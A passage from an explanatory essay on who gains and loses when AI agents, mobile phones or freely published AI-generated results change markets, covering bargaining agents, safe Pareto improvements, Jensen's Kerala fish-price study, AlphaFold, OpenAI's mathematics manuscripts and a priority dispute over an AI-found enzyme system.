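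Some deals may also have left people worse off than if there had been no market. Claude bought one employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic was impressed that the agent had guessed his taste so well, but it is hard to see what he gained from a second one. A person who lets an agent make every decision can lose even when the other side bargains fairly, because the agent may be wrong about what the person wants.

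### When everyone can bargain cheaply

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, make the general case that AI agents may soon cut transaction costs dramatically by comparing prices, negotiating terms and drawing up contracts very cheaply. Some would replace estate agents and other intermediaries. More importantly, others would arrange deals that nobody attempts now because finding a partner costs more than the deal is worth. On Calabresi's reasoning, an invention of this kind moves the limit of what is possible.

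The five economists expect agents to be most useful where people already pay someone to bargain for them, as in buying a house. An ordinary family does this perhaps once a decade and faces professionals who do it every day. An agent that has learned from millions of sales could give the family a professional's experience. Selling is easier to delegate than buying, since a seller mainly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about schools, noise, light and the commute. The duplicate snowboard shows what can go wrong when an agent has to guess such preferences.

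Agents also have the advantage that they don't tire of haggling as people do. An agent can start negotiating for a summer rental a year and a half early and talk to many owners at once. If only one tenant does this, she will probably get a better price. If every tenant does it, each owner has to deal with many agents, most of which will rent somewhere else. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion, citing employers who receive floods of applications written with AI. Messages take little effort to send, and the sender doesn't bear the burden of reading them. A small fee per message would discourage the least serious ones, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents for collecting their pages.

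Better bargaining for consumers will also hurt some sellers. Many people choose phone contracts that don't suit the way they use their phones, and phone companies profit from the mistake. An agent that picked the right contract would take that profit away. Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to respond by making their prices harder to compare. People without agents would then face more confusing prices and be worse off, even though they had no part in the change.

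AI agents that bargain for their users may not lower prices. Shops continued to charge very different prices for the same thing after the internet made prices easy to compare, although many economists had expected these differences to disappear. Agents could add to them if they help sellers tailor products and prices to each customer. An agent that tells a shop exactly what its user likes may get her a better product, but it may also reveal that she would pay more for it.

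Who supplies the agent will also matter. A shopper could bring an agent that works on every site, or use the shop's own, which would know the stock better but might steer her towards what the shop wants to sell. One of the five economists, Andrey Fradkin, worked for Amazon when they wrote the chapter, though they don't obviously favour either kind of agent. They consider the overall effect on welfare an open question. Project Deal cannot settle it, because its participants were all individuals with equal budgets and no shop was trying to confuse them.

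### Instructions that leave no user worse off

In Project Deal, two agents who failed to agree left both users where they had started. Some failed bargains are much worse, because each side threatens harm and neither backs down. Cleverness does not reliably prevent this, because two agents that can bind themselves to a position may each commit to demanding 60% before learning that the other has done the same.

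In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) propose reducing the damage from such failures through what they call a safe Pareto improvement. People who delegate a negotiation change their representatives' instructions so that everyone does at least as well as they would have under the original instructions, however the negotiation would have gone.

In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army. An unarmed country that faces an armed one gets invaded, so both will raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they fight a terrible war. Each parliament trusts its commission but does not know what it will decide.

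Under the new instructions, neither commission may raise an army. Each must also treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war, perhaps because its parliament will pay it on that basis. To the commissions the choice looks the same as before, but the countries no longer suffer the war. These are the real payoffs to Aliceland and Bobbesia, in that order:

| What the commissions choose | Original instructions | New instructions |
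|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 (war) | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland demands, Bobbesia yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields, Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the commissions choose as they would have before, the countries do better in the first row and equally well in the others. Neither country can gain by secretly keeping its army, because the new instructions apply only if the other country has given matching ones. If it has not, the commission raises an army and demands the desert.

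The countries could have agreed to take 1 each, but if Aliceland expected Bobbesia to yield, it would refuse, because it would be giving up 2. Bobbesia might be equally confident that Aliceland would yield. The countries don't have to settle who is right to adopt the new instructions, because a country that would have won the desert still wins it. For the same reason, the instructions don't help a country that would have yielded. They remove the waste but don't make an unfair division fairer.

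If the assumptions hold, neither country ends up worse off than it would have been, even after the fact. This is an unusually strong kind of gain without losers. The pair who shared a bicycle gained on average, but one of them might regret it.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change what they choose. They also assume that representatives make equivalent choices in any two games with the same structure, even if the options have different names. Each side must also be able to see the other's instructions and trust that they are binding, and the representatives must not be able to make further commitments of their own.

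I would expect a careful parliament to worry about the equivalent-games assumption in particular, because the commissions know that no real war can follow.

A bolder commission in Bobbesia might demand the desert where it would otherwise have yielded, and Aliceland would then get 1 instead of 2. Paying the commissions as if a clash were a war helps only if they care only about their pay. An AI agent would likewise have to take the altered payoffs as seriously as real ones. The names of the options can matter too, since people often coordinate on whichever option stands out. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this and leave such cases aside.

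Later work uses other methods. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, let programs renegotiate. The programs compute the outcome they would reach by default and, if it is wasteful, replace it with one that is better for both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, allow the players to pay each other. In tests on many randomly generated two-player games, these payments made safe improvements substantially more common.

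They also suggest bringing in an outsider. In their version of Chicken, two players can each dare or swerve. If both dare, they lose 9 each, and every other outcome is worth 6 to them in total. They could agree to play the game only on paper and always carry out an outcome worth 6. If both dare on paper, they pay the 24 they have saved to an outsider, who bought the right to this payment in advance. Each player then faces the same payoffs as before, plus a share of the sale price. If the outsider expects each player to dare one time in six, both will dare one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds. The players gain whatever happens, but the outsider has made an ordinary bet and loses the purchase price 35 times out of 36.

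Many games have more than one safe improvement, and the players may disagree about which to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tend to make this disagreement harder to resolve, because they let one player take a larger share of the gain. The agents must then bargain again, and if they fail, they play the original game.

New instructions cannot get around the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite found, either. The two parliaments know what war and oil are worth to each other, but only a bicycle seller knows what her bicycle is worth to her, and she can misstate it to her own agent. The seller and buyer in that example can still expect no more than 84% of the possible gain under any instructions that both would accept in advance.

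The guarantee also covers only the players. Instructions that kept two shops out of a price war would be a safe Pareto improvement for the shops, but not for their customers.

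## Mobile phones and fish prices in Kerala

Better information might help both buyers and sellers if it leads sellers to customers who would otherwise go without, whereas a price war helps customers only at the shops' expense. The best-known evidence for this comes from *The Digital Provide* (Jensen 2007), which studied what happened when sardine fishers in Kerala, on India's south-west coast, got mobile phones. The Oxford Internet Institute describes it as reportedly the most cited academic article on information technology in developing countries. For years, nearly every international report on the subject cited Jensen's article, a similar one on millet markets in Niger, or both.

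### Unsold fish a few kilometres from buyers

Before mobile phones, boats took their catch to their home beach. Sardines spoiled quickly, most markets were open only from 5 to 8 in the morning, and a boat could visit only one market a day. A crew with full nets might suspect that its neighbours had also done well and that the price at home would be low. But it couldn't tell whether the price at the next beach would be better, so it sold at home.

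On Tuesday 14 January 1997, eleven boats at Badagara found no buyers left and dumped their fish in the sea. At Chombala, seven kilometres north, fish sold for 9.9 rupees (about 27 cents) a kilogram, and 15 buyers were about to leave without any. Another 12 were leaving Quilandi, 15 kilometres south of Badagara. The average boat was carrying 381 kilograms, and fuel for a 15-kilometre trip cost about 205 rupees. Jensen estimates that a boat at Badagara was forgoing as much as 3,400 rupees, or $94. The eleven boats could not all have earned that much, because their fish would have lowered the price at the other beaches, but even a low price would have been better than nothing.

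The bicycle seller in the earlier example had a reason to hide her lowest price, but a crew with unsold fish and a buyer with an empty van would each have been happy for the other to know their situation.

### Three dates on which phones arrived

Phone companies extended coverage along the coast city by city, starting with the largest. They reached Kozhikode in January 1997, Kannur in July 1998 and Kasaragod in May 2000. The signal carried about 25 kilometres out to sea, which covered much of the area where sardine boats worked. The staggered rollout gave Jensen a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control affect some people and not others, much as a deliberate experiment would. If phones made the difference, each area should have changed when its coverage began, while areas still without coverage should not have.

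Every Tuesday from September 1996 to May 2001, his survey asked 300 fishing crews at 15 beaches what they had caught, where they had sold it and for how much. The table compares the period just before coverage reached each area with the period just after:

| | Kozhikode | Kannur | Kasaragod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews selling away from home | 0% → 34% | 0% → 36% | 0% → 30% |
| Gap between highest and lowest price (rupees per kg) | 7.60 → 1.86 | 7.30 → 1.79 | 7.60 → 2.56 |
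| Crews unable to sell their catch | 8% → 0% | 4% → 0% | 6% → 0% |

The areas without phones barely changed in the meantime. Eventually, 60 to 75% of crews had a phone, compared with fewer than 5% of the general population at the time. According to Jensen, a crew would call several buyers in different markets and agree on a price while still at sea.

The markets improved suddenly on three separate dates, in a different place each time, so economic growth or a change in fishing policy is an unlikely explanation. Jensen also found that crews had not started catching different amounts. He could not directly test whether phones had changed any secret price-fixing among buyers. But when he applied the relationship between supply and price from before the phones to the amounts of fish later landed at each beach, he predicted most of the fall in price differences. The movement of fish between beaches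 is therefore enough to explain most of the fall, without any change in price-fixing.

The average crew took in 205 rupees more a day and spent 72 more, mainly on phone calls and fuel, so its profit rose by 133 rupees, or about 9%. It received about 5% less per kilogram, but it sold more fish because it no longer had to dump any. Crews with phones gained 184 rupees a day. Crews without phones gained 97, because on days with too many fish, the crews with phones went elsewhere and left the local buyers to them.

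Customers gained much less. The retail price of sardines fell by about 4%, which might be due to chance. Jensen values the total benefit to customers at 0.14 rupees per person per day, or about 4 rupees a month for someone who spent 678 rupees a month in total.

### Who lost on a given day

These averages include days on which phones made some people worse off. Suppose boats from one town catch 100 kilograms and boats from another catch 900. In each town, the price in rupees per kilogram is 10 minus the number of hundreds of kilograms on sale. Without phones, fish cost 9 rupees in the first town and 1 rupee in the second. With phones, boats from the second town take 400 kilograms to the first, and the price is 5 rupees in both. The results, adapted from an example of Jensen's and ignoring fuel and phone costs, are:

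| Benefit in rupees | Without phones | With phones | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishers with the poor catch | 900 | 500 | −400 |
| Fishers with the good catch | 900 | 4,500 | +3,600 |
| Customers in the town with few fish | 50 | 1,250 | +1,200 |
| Customers in the town with many fish | 4,050 | 1,250 | −2,800 |
| **Total** | **5,900** | **7,500** | **+1,600** |

For customers, the benefit is the difference between the most they would have paid for their fish and what they did pay.

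If each town has the good catch half the time, its fishers gain an average of 1,600 rupees on such a day, but its customers lose an average of 800. Phones could therefore have hurt customers even in the long run. Jensen recognises that theory alone doesn't settle who gains. Kerala's customers probably avoided this loss because boats had been throwing fish away, and taking that fish to another beach instead of dumping it in the sea left nobody with less to eat.

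Some customers probably still lost. A household that bought sardines only on days when they were very cheap would have found that those days no longer came, as Jensen acknowledges in a footnote. Most people could expect to gain from phones overall, though perhaps not that household, and on almost any given morning some people did worse than they would have without phones.

### What later visitors found

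*On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists* (Srinivasan and Burrell, 2015) draws on 80 interviews conducted over three months in northern Kerala in 2012. Srinivasan and Burrell found no reason to reject Jensen's conclusion that phones had made the markets more efficient, but they found that phoning to compare prices mattered mainly to the biggest operations. Ring-seine crews of 45 to 50 people surround whole shoals with a net and fill carrier boats that hold 4 to 6 tonnes each. A difference of one rupee per kilogram is worth 5,000 rupees on a 5-tonne load. A gillnet boat with a crew of four or five brings back 400 to 500 kilograms, so the same difference is worth only 400 to 500 rupees, and the tired crew would rather sell at home and rest. One gillnet owner had sold elsewhere only five or six times in the past year, each time because he had been fishing there.

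The large crews could also sell at other beaches because they deliberately borrowed from investors in several places, who auctioned their fish there for a commission. Other crews had to sell to their lenders, and some buyers colluded to keep prices down. Jensen's interviewees had reported neither practice. The fishing business may have changed in the intervening decade, or his interviewees may have been less open about these practices.

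A fisher who must sell to one creditor does not benefit from learning that prices are higher at the next beach. For this reason, Srinivasan and Burrell attribute part of the gains to fishers' cooperatives. Since the 1980s, the cooperatives had offered loans and hired auctioneers, which weakened the financiers who used to set the price of the catch they bought. Fishers also valued phones for making sure an auctioneer was waiting and for calling for help at sea, and a call that saves a crew that has run out of fuel has no obvious loser.

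Steyn (2016), in *A Critique of the Claims About Mobile Phones and Kerala Fisherman*, rejects Jensen's conclusion altogether. In 2014 he and a colleague visited fourteen landing places along the coast and talked informally with more than a hundred people. They found nobody who used a phone to choose where to sell. Fishers said they owed their catch to a financier, could buy subsidised fuel only at their home port, or didn't trust strangers at other beaches. Trawlers worked too far out to get a signal.

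Some of this criticism is fair. Jensen's survey recorded whether crews used a phone but apparently not what for, and the 15 beaches he studied were all in the north, while the south has most of Kerala's rowing boats. His findings may not apply in the south, let alone to farmers in other countries. Jensen expected the largest gains to be in goods that spoil quickly.

But the critique doesn't explain Jensen's results. Steyn says that fishers in only one of the three areas began selling elsewhere, but he has misread a sentence about the period when only that area had phones. Fishers in the other two areas did the same when their own coverage began. Jensen's main finding is that prices at different beaches became more alike. The causes Steyn suggests for higher fish prices, such as money sent home by migrants, smaller families or new landlines, would not have produced that change on three separate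 dates. Trawlers aren't relevant, because Jensen studied sardine boats that worked closer to shore. Whatever crews used their phones for, about a third of them started selling at other beaches.

Jensen had already noticed that better roads had made it cheaper to move fish by land, so wholesalers were doing more to even out prices and fishers were doing less. This change could reconcile his findings with Steyn's, because visitors in 2012 or 2014 would have met fewer crews who called around for prices, even if phones had transformed the markets in 1997.

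### Boat builders who lost their customers

Fishers who landed at other beaches also learned about the boat builders there. Before phones, they had mostly bought from a local builder, and they could judge how long his boats would last better than they could judge anyone else's. According to a World Bank blog's summary of research by the economists Robert Jensen and Nolan Miller, the share of fishers selling in their local market fell from 95% to about 60% as phones arrived. Jensen and Miller (2018), in *Market Integration, Demand, and the Growth of Firms*, found that the better builders then won customers and grew, while worse ones went out of business. The average boat improved, workers specialised more, boats cost less to build, and fishers paid less for a boat of a given quality.

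For a builder who closed, a phone mast was a disaster. Economists nevertheless see no inefficiency in this. Suppose a local builder charges 40,000 rupees for a boat that lasts four years, and a builder down the coast charges 45,000 for one that lasts six. If the boats cost 36,000 and 39,000 rupees to build, the figures per year of use are:

| Rupees per year of use | Local builder | Distant builder |
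|---|---|---|
| Price to the fisher | 10,000 | 7,500 |
| Cost of timber and labour | 9,000 | 6,500 |
| Builder's profit | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the fisher switches, he saves 2,500 rupees a year. The local builder loses 1,000 and the distant one gains 1,000, so their profits cancel out. The net gain is the 2,500 rupees' worth of timber and labour no longer used to replace boats so often. Keeping the local builder in business would waste that amount every year to protect an income of 1,000, so economists treat the local builder's loss as a price effect on others and leave it out of the calculation.

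Under a unanimity rule, the local builder could veto the change, just as the baker could veto cheaper bread. The fisher could pay the builder 1,000 a year and still be 1,500 ahead, which makes the switch a potential Pareto improvement. But customers do not normally compensate businesses they stop using. The calculation also assumes that the builder's workers find other jobs at the same pay, but a carpenter who has built boats for twenty years may not.

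The builder was worse off for losing customers, even though he had no right to those who had stayed only because they knew no better. Type O patients had no right to their places in the kidney queue either, and a longer wait was still a loss to them. The builder is a stronger example for Caplan's view that price changes always hurt someone than the hardware shop that missed one sale. Although knowledge of who builds good boats is non-rival, builders still compete for customers, because a fisher who buys from one builder doesn't need a boat from another.

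A unanimity rule that relied on objections would probably have missed the boat builders who lost their businesses because of phones. In 1997, hardly any of them could have guessed that a phone mast would lead sardine crews to sell at other beaches and compare boats there. Jensen's first study didn't count builders. Phones came close to a gain without losers if we consider only fishers and their customers in 2001, but within a few years they had put some other people along the coast out of work.

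### When everyone would rather not know

The builder loses while others gain. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1971 that information can also make everyone worse off before the fact.

Suppose two farmers each have a crop that would normally be worth 100, but one of the two crops will fail, with equal odds for each. If the farmers agree in advance to split the surviving crop, each is sure to get 50. But if they both learn whose crop will fail before they make the agreement, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so one ends up with 100 and the other with nothing.

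Each farmer's average income is 50 either way, but most people would prefer the certain 50. A common way to represent this is to measure the value of an income by its square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. The agreement is then worth √50, or 7.07, to each farmer. With the announcement, each can expect only

½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5.

An income of 25 would also be worth √25 = 5, so for each farmer the announcement is as bad as losing half of a guaranteed 50. Both would vote beforehand to keep it secret, although the lucky farmer is glad once he hears it, because he has 100 instead of 50.

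The order of events matters. If the farmers sign a binding agreement first, the announcement does no harm. But each has a motive to find out secretly before signing. A farmer who knows that his crop is safe can refuse to share, and one who knows that it will fail can sign. If the other farmer suspects nothing, the expected values are:

| | Second farmer doesn't look | Second farmer looks |
|---|---|---|
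| **First farmer doesn't look** | 7.07 each | First 3.54, second 8.54 |
| **First farmer looks** | First 8.54, second 3.54 | 5 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. If both look at the forecast, they lose the insurance they both wanted, and they might even pay for the forecast.

In this example nobody can do anything useful with the information. If the warning came early enough for the unlucky farmer to save part of his crop, both farmers might want to hear it, even if it meant losing their insurance. For that, he would have to save a little more than 17 of the 100, since ½ × √100 + ½ × √17.2 is about 7.07.

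Kerala's fishers also lost a kind of insurance. Before phones, a poor catch usually brought a high price and a good catch a low one. In the example of the two towns, fishers earned 900 rupees whether they sold 100 kilograms at 9 rupees or 900 at 1 rupee. With phones they earn 500 on a bad day and 4,500 on a good one. Jensen notes that phones made profits more variable, though he thinks fishers can easily even out their income from one day to the next. Even if they couldn't, they would still be better off with phones by the square-root measure, with an expected value of about 44.7 compared with 30, because they also learned where to take fish they would otherwise have sold for very little.

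## Scientific results produced by AI and given away

Information left the two farmers without insurance and some boat builders without their customers. A theorem or the shape of a protein seems safer. It doesn't reveal who has been unlucky, and it is non-rival, so one more user takes nothing from the others.

Finding something out can be expensive, but passing it on costs almost nothing. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1962 that the best use of an existing result is therefore to give it to everyone who can benefit. Suppose a result is worth $5,000 each to 1,000 people and $500 each to another 1,000. An owner who can set only one price earns most by charging $5,000. The second group then misses out on $500,000 of benefit, even though giving them the result would cost almost nothing.

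Arrow also explained that firms rarely give results away because they could not then recover the cost of their research. Even selling a result is awkward, because buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they don't need to pay.

Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on the same property in 1990. Let A stand for designs and other knowledge, and X for workers, machines and everything else that a second factory would need again. Two identical factories make twice as much as one, using the same designs:

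F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X).

If a factory doubles its workers and machines and also improves its designs, its output more than doubles. But if competition makes the factory pay workers and machine owners exactly what they add to output, those payments use up all its revenue and leave nothing for the designer. Research therefore has to be funded by taxes, donations or prices above cost.

An AI company that publishes its results for free is a donor, even if it hopes to gain publicity. Calabresi's complaint about unwilling taxpayers does not apply to such a gift.

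### AlphaFold's protein database

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs bind to it. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. Since the 1970s, structural biologists have deposited their results in a free public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Google DeepMind used that archive to train AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids.

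In July 2021, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of about 350,000 protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, including those of nearly every human protein. A year later they expanded it to more than 200 million, when the archive of experimentally determined structures held about 190,000. Anyone can use the predictions, including companies. By DeepMind's own count in late 2025, more than three million researchers in over 190 countries had used AlphaFold.

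AlphaFold's predictions vary in quality, so each comes with a confidence score for every amino acid. For the first set of human proteins, DeepMind's researchers reported confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids, while experiments had covered 17%. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared the predictions with experimental data in 2024 and concluded that the predictions are useful hypotheses that speed up experiments but don't replace them. Even among the parts with the highest confidence scores, roughly one in ten had serious errors.

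Experimental biologists therefore still had work to do, and the database made some of it easier. Andrei Lupas, an evolutionary biologist in Germany, had spent about a decade trying to interpret his measurements of one protein. Starting from an AlphaFold prediction, his group worked out the structure in half an hour. In 2025, the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, found that AlphaFold 2 was associated with an increase of more than 40% in the new experimental structures that its users submitted. Laboratories that adopted AlphaFold may have been more productive anyway, so it may not have caused the whole increase, but the figure is evidence that AlphaFold had not made experimental work redundant.

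The evidence on drug research is more mixed. In 2023, Masha Karelina and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold's predictions could show how known drugs attach to their targets. The predictions did no better than older computer models and much worse than experimental structures. A year later, Jiankun Lyu and colleagues searched very large collections of molecules for possible drugs, first using predicted structures of two receptors and then using experimental ones. About the same proportion of the most promising molecules from each search worked in laboratory tests. AlphaFold can evidently help a chemist find a starting point, but turning that into a medicine still takes years of chemistry and clinical trials, which knowing a protein's shape does little to shorten.

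The most likely losers were academics who had been building their own prediction programs. DeepMind first beat them in 2018, at a contest the field holds every two years. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who worked on the same problem, wrote afterwards that many academics, including himself, were anxious about their place in the field. David Baker, the best-known rival, recovered well. His group published a comparable program the same week that DeepMind released AlphaFold's code, and in 2024 his work on designing new proteins won him a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, alongside two of AlphaFold's creators. A doctoral student halfway through a small improvement to the old methods would have had less to fall back on.

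### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

AlphaFold was trained on structures that biologists had already made public, and it gave those biologists something they could use. Mathematicians have been much less welcoming to a larger gift of AI results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and judged 722 of the resulting manuscripts significant enough to publish. It posted them online on 6 October 2026 under an open licence, in 372 groups of related results. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. OpenAI did not disclose the model's name or the prompts.

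One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. The stronger Riemann hypothesis, which remains open, places all the nontrivial zeros where the real part is exactly 1/2. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, as saying that a human who proved the weaker result would immediately win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

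OpenAI translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports 300 formalised results, which would be 42% of the manuscripts or 81% of the groups, depending on what OpenAI counts as a result. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told the website Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, which fits better with the lower share.

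Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a wrong sign in one of them, and revised 14 others. Lean would catch a wrong sign, but mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims and judge whether the result matters.

A theorem is non-rival, but checking it uses up the limited time of the few people who can. If two experts spent a month on each of the 372 groups, the work would take 62 person-years. A mathematician who works on one of these problems can't safely ignore a paper that claims to solve it, even if the paper is unsolicited and badly written. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the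 paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

Two days after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. This was predictable, as The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* reports that the association's 752 members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. The doubts of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence matter more, because OpenAI had consulted it about the release. The group has warned that companies using private models for research could create a two-tier system and leave other mathematicians behind. According to the association, the group had also advised AI companies not to test advanced problems on such models. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences to help people understand the results.

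Some mathematicians also lost work in progress. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, said that the release had wiped out the entire research programmes of some early-career mathematicians, as Tom's Hardware reports, but he did not say how many. He and Levent Alpöge also accuse OpenAI of using their data and ideas in its earlier work on the equations of fluid motion, which the company denies. His claim about the lost research is still plausible, because a model that settled hundreds of open problems probably solved some that people were already working on, and a student who has spent three years on one of them may have nothing left to submit.

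### Who found the enzymes?

Anthropic faces a similar accusation over a discovery in biology. The company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Anthropic's AI agents made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The agents were looking for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. The same work might have taken an experienced scientist weeks or months.

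An AI agent noticed a long row of repeated DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in jumbo phages, large viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats are each about 200 letters long, and next to them is a gene for an unknown partner protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that the repeats appear as separate pieces of RNA during an infection, which suggests that the virus uses them for something. Their function is still unknown, and nobody has shown that the system can edit a gene.

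Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He first came across them in 2022, and his name is on a company's 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group nicknamed the systems "jumbotrons" and had found the repeats and the partner protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, but had not published them. Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on jumbotrons. In a later interview carried by Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he said Claude could also read some of the project's files and messages.

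Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them.

Mestre's claim to have known about the enzymes first is well supported. New York Times reporters saw messages and figures documenting his research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and others had been discussing the systems with Mestre for years. The evidence that Mestre's work reached Claude's training data is much weaker. He points out that the agents found something rare very quickly, and that they turned to the same 2022 experiment his group had analysed. But anyone looking for RNA made by jumbo phages might have chosen that experiment, and Mestre concedes that "coincidences happen".

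Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought a more likely explanation was that scientists had guided the search more than "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic's biologists did give the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases to start from, and four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin. But Yoon and colleagues cite session records in which Claude recognised the repeats by looking directly at the DNA. Those records are good evidence of how an agent noticed the pattern, but they can't rule out that something in the model's training made it more likely to look there. Outsiders would need to examine the prompts and training data to find out.

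Independent discovery is plausible, since other people were close to a similar finding. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited a Stanford team with independently describing a comparable but distinct system.

Mestre loses the chance to announce the discovery first, whether or not the agents used his material. He didn't know he was in a race, and if they did use it, he also helped his rival to win. He has since begun winding down his projects with Claude, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before giving unpublished results to such tools. That would harm other people too, because scientists who hide their work from an AI model lose its help and may publish later.

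### What it costs to come second

Scientists call losing such a race "getting scooped". Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much scooped teams lose, using the archive of protein structures that DeepMind used to train AlphaFold. Structural biology suits this because two teams working on the same protein are looking for the same answer. Journals also require teams to deposit a structure in the archive before publication. The archive keeps it hidden until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months after the deposit.

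If two teams deposit the same structure before either deposit becomes public, neither can have copied the other's. The team whose structure comes out first wins the race. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. The winners were not random, so better laboratories might have won more often, which would make losing look more harmful than it is. But famous teams lost some races to obscure ones and won others, and Hill and Stein adjusted for the differences they could observe.

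Losing the race did limited harm. Scooped projects were 2.6% less likely to reach publication and nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the field's top ten journals. Their papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners' papers, which amounts to 44% of the two papers' combined citations. The difference shrank to 4% between papers in the same journal, so most of the gap came from where the papers were published.

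Scientists expect much worse, as Hill and Stein found when they surveyed 822 structural biologists:

| | What biologists expected | What the archive showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first, once a paper is with a journal | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that the losing team still publishes | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by the losing team | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the first and last rows gives a rough expected loss of 16% of a paper's citations based on the biologists' beliefs, but only 0.6% based on the archive's data.

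Being scooped does more harm to people early in their careers. Scooped scientists' later work received 20% fewer citations than the winners' did, with a gap of 34% for novices and 16% for veterans. A prestigious laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65% of the two papers' citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a prestigious one received only 46%. These figures are discouraging for a recent doctoral graduate whose results Anthropic has announced first.

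Most of the races in the study were between teams that had both finished. Mathematicians with half a proof are more like another group Hill and Stein examined, teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. Those teams took 1.4 years longer than teams scooped after depositing. They used the time to add more structures and say more about what the protein does, and they often used the winner's structure to help solve their own. A mathematician may find it harder to build on a rival's result, because a second proof of a theorem is valuable mainly if it explains something new, while a second measurement of a protein helps to confirm the first. Also, no biologist in the study lost to a competitor that settled hundreds of problems in one day.

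Priority is a positional good because only one team can be first. The winner's extra credit doesn't make a protein's structure more useful to a chemist, though the hope of winning it may bring the structure out sooner. Rushing also lowers quality. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that biologists in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months faster than others, and that the structures were of significantly lower quality. A team that would rather work carefully still has a reason to rush if it thinks its rival will.

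### Losing customers to a better product

Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after Anthropic announced its enzymes, although nobody had shown that they could edit genes. If the announcement caused the fall, investors were guessing that a new tool might one day take those companies' customers. Economists call taking customers from existing firms in this way "business stealing". Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt made it part of a theory of growth in 1992. In their model, each inventor displaces the previous one and earns a monopoly profit until somebody invents something better.

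Suppose patients value a drug at $120 million a year and pay $100 million for it. A rival invents a slightly better drug, worth $130 million to them, and sells it for the same total. The old drug disappears from the market. Ignoring the costs of manufacture, the results in millions of dollars a year are:

| | Old drug | New drug | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Old drug's maker | 100 | 0 | −100 |
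| New drug's maker | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| **Total** | **120** | **130** | **+10** |

If developing the new drug cost the equivalent of $40 million a year, its maker would be $60 million ahead, but society would be $30 million worse off. Firms have a reason to do too much research because $100 million moves from one company to the other.

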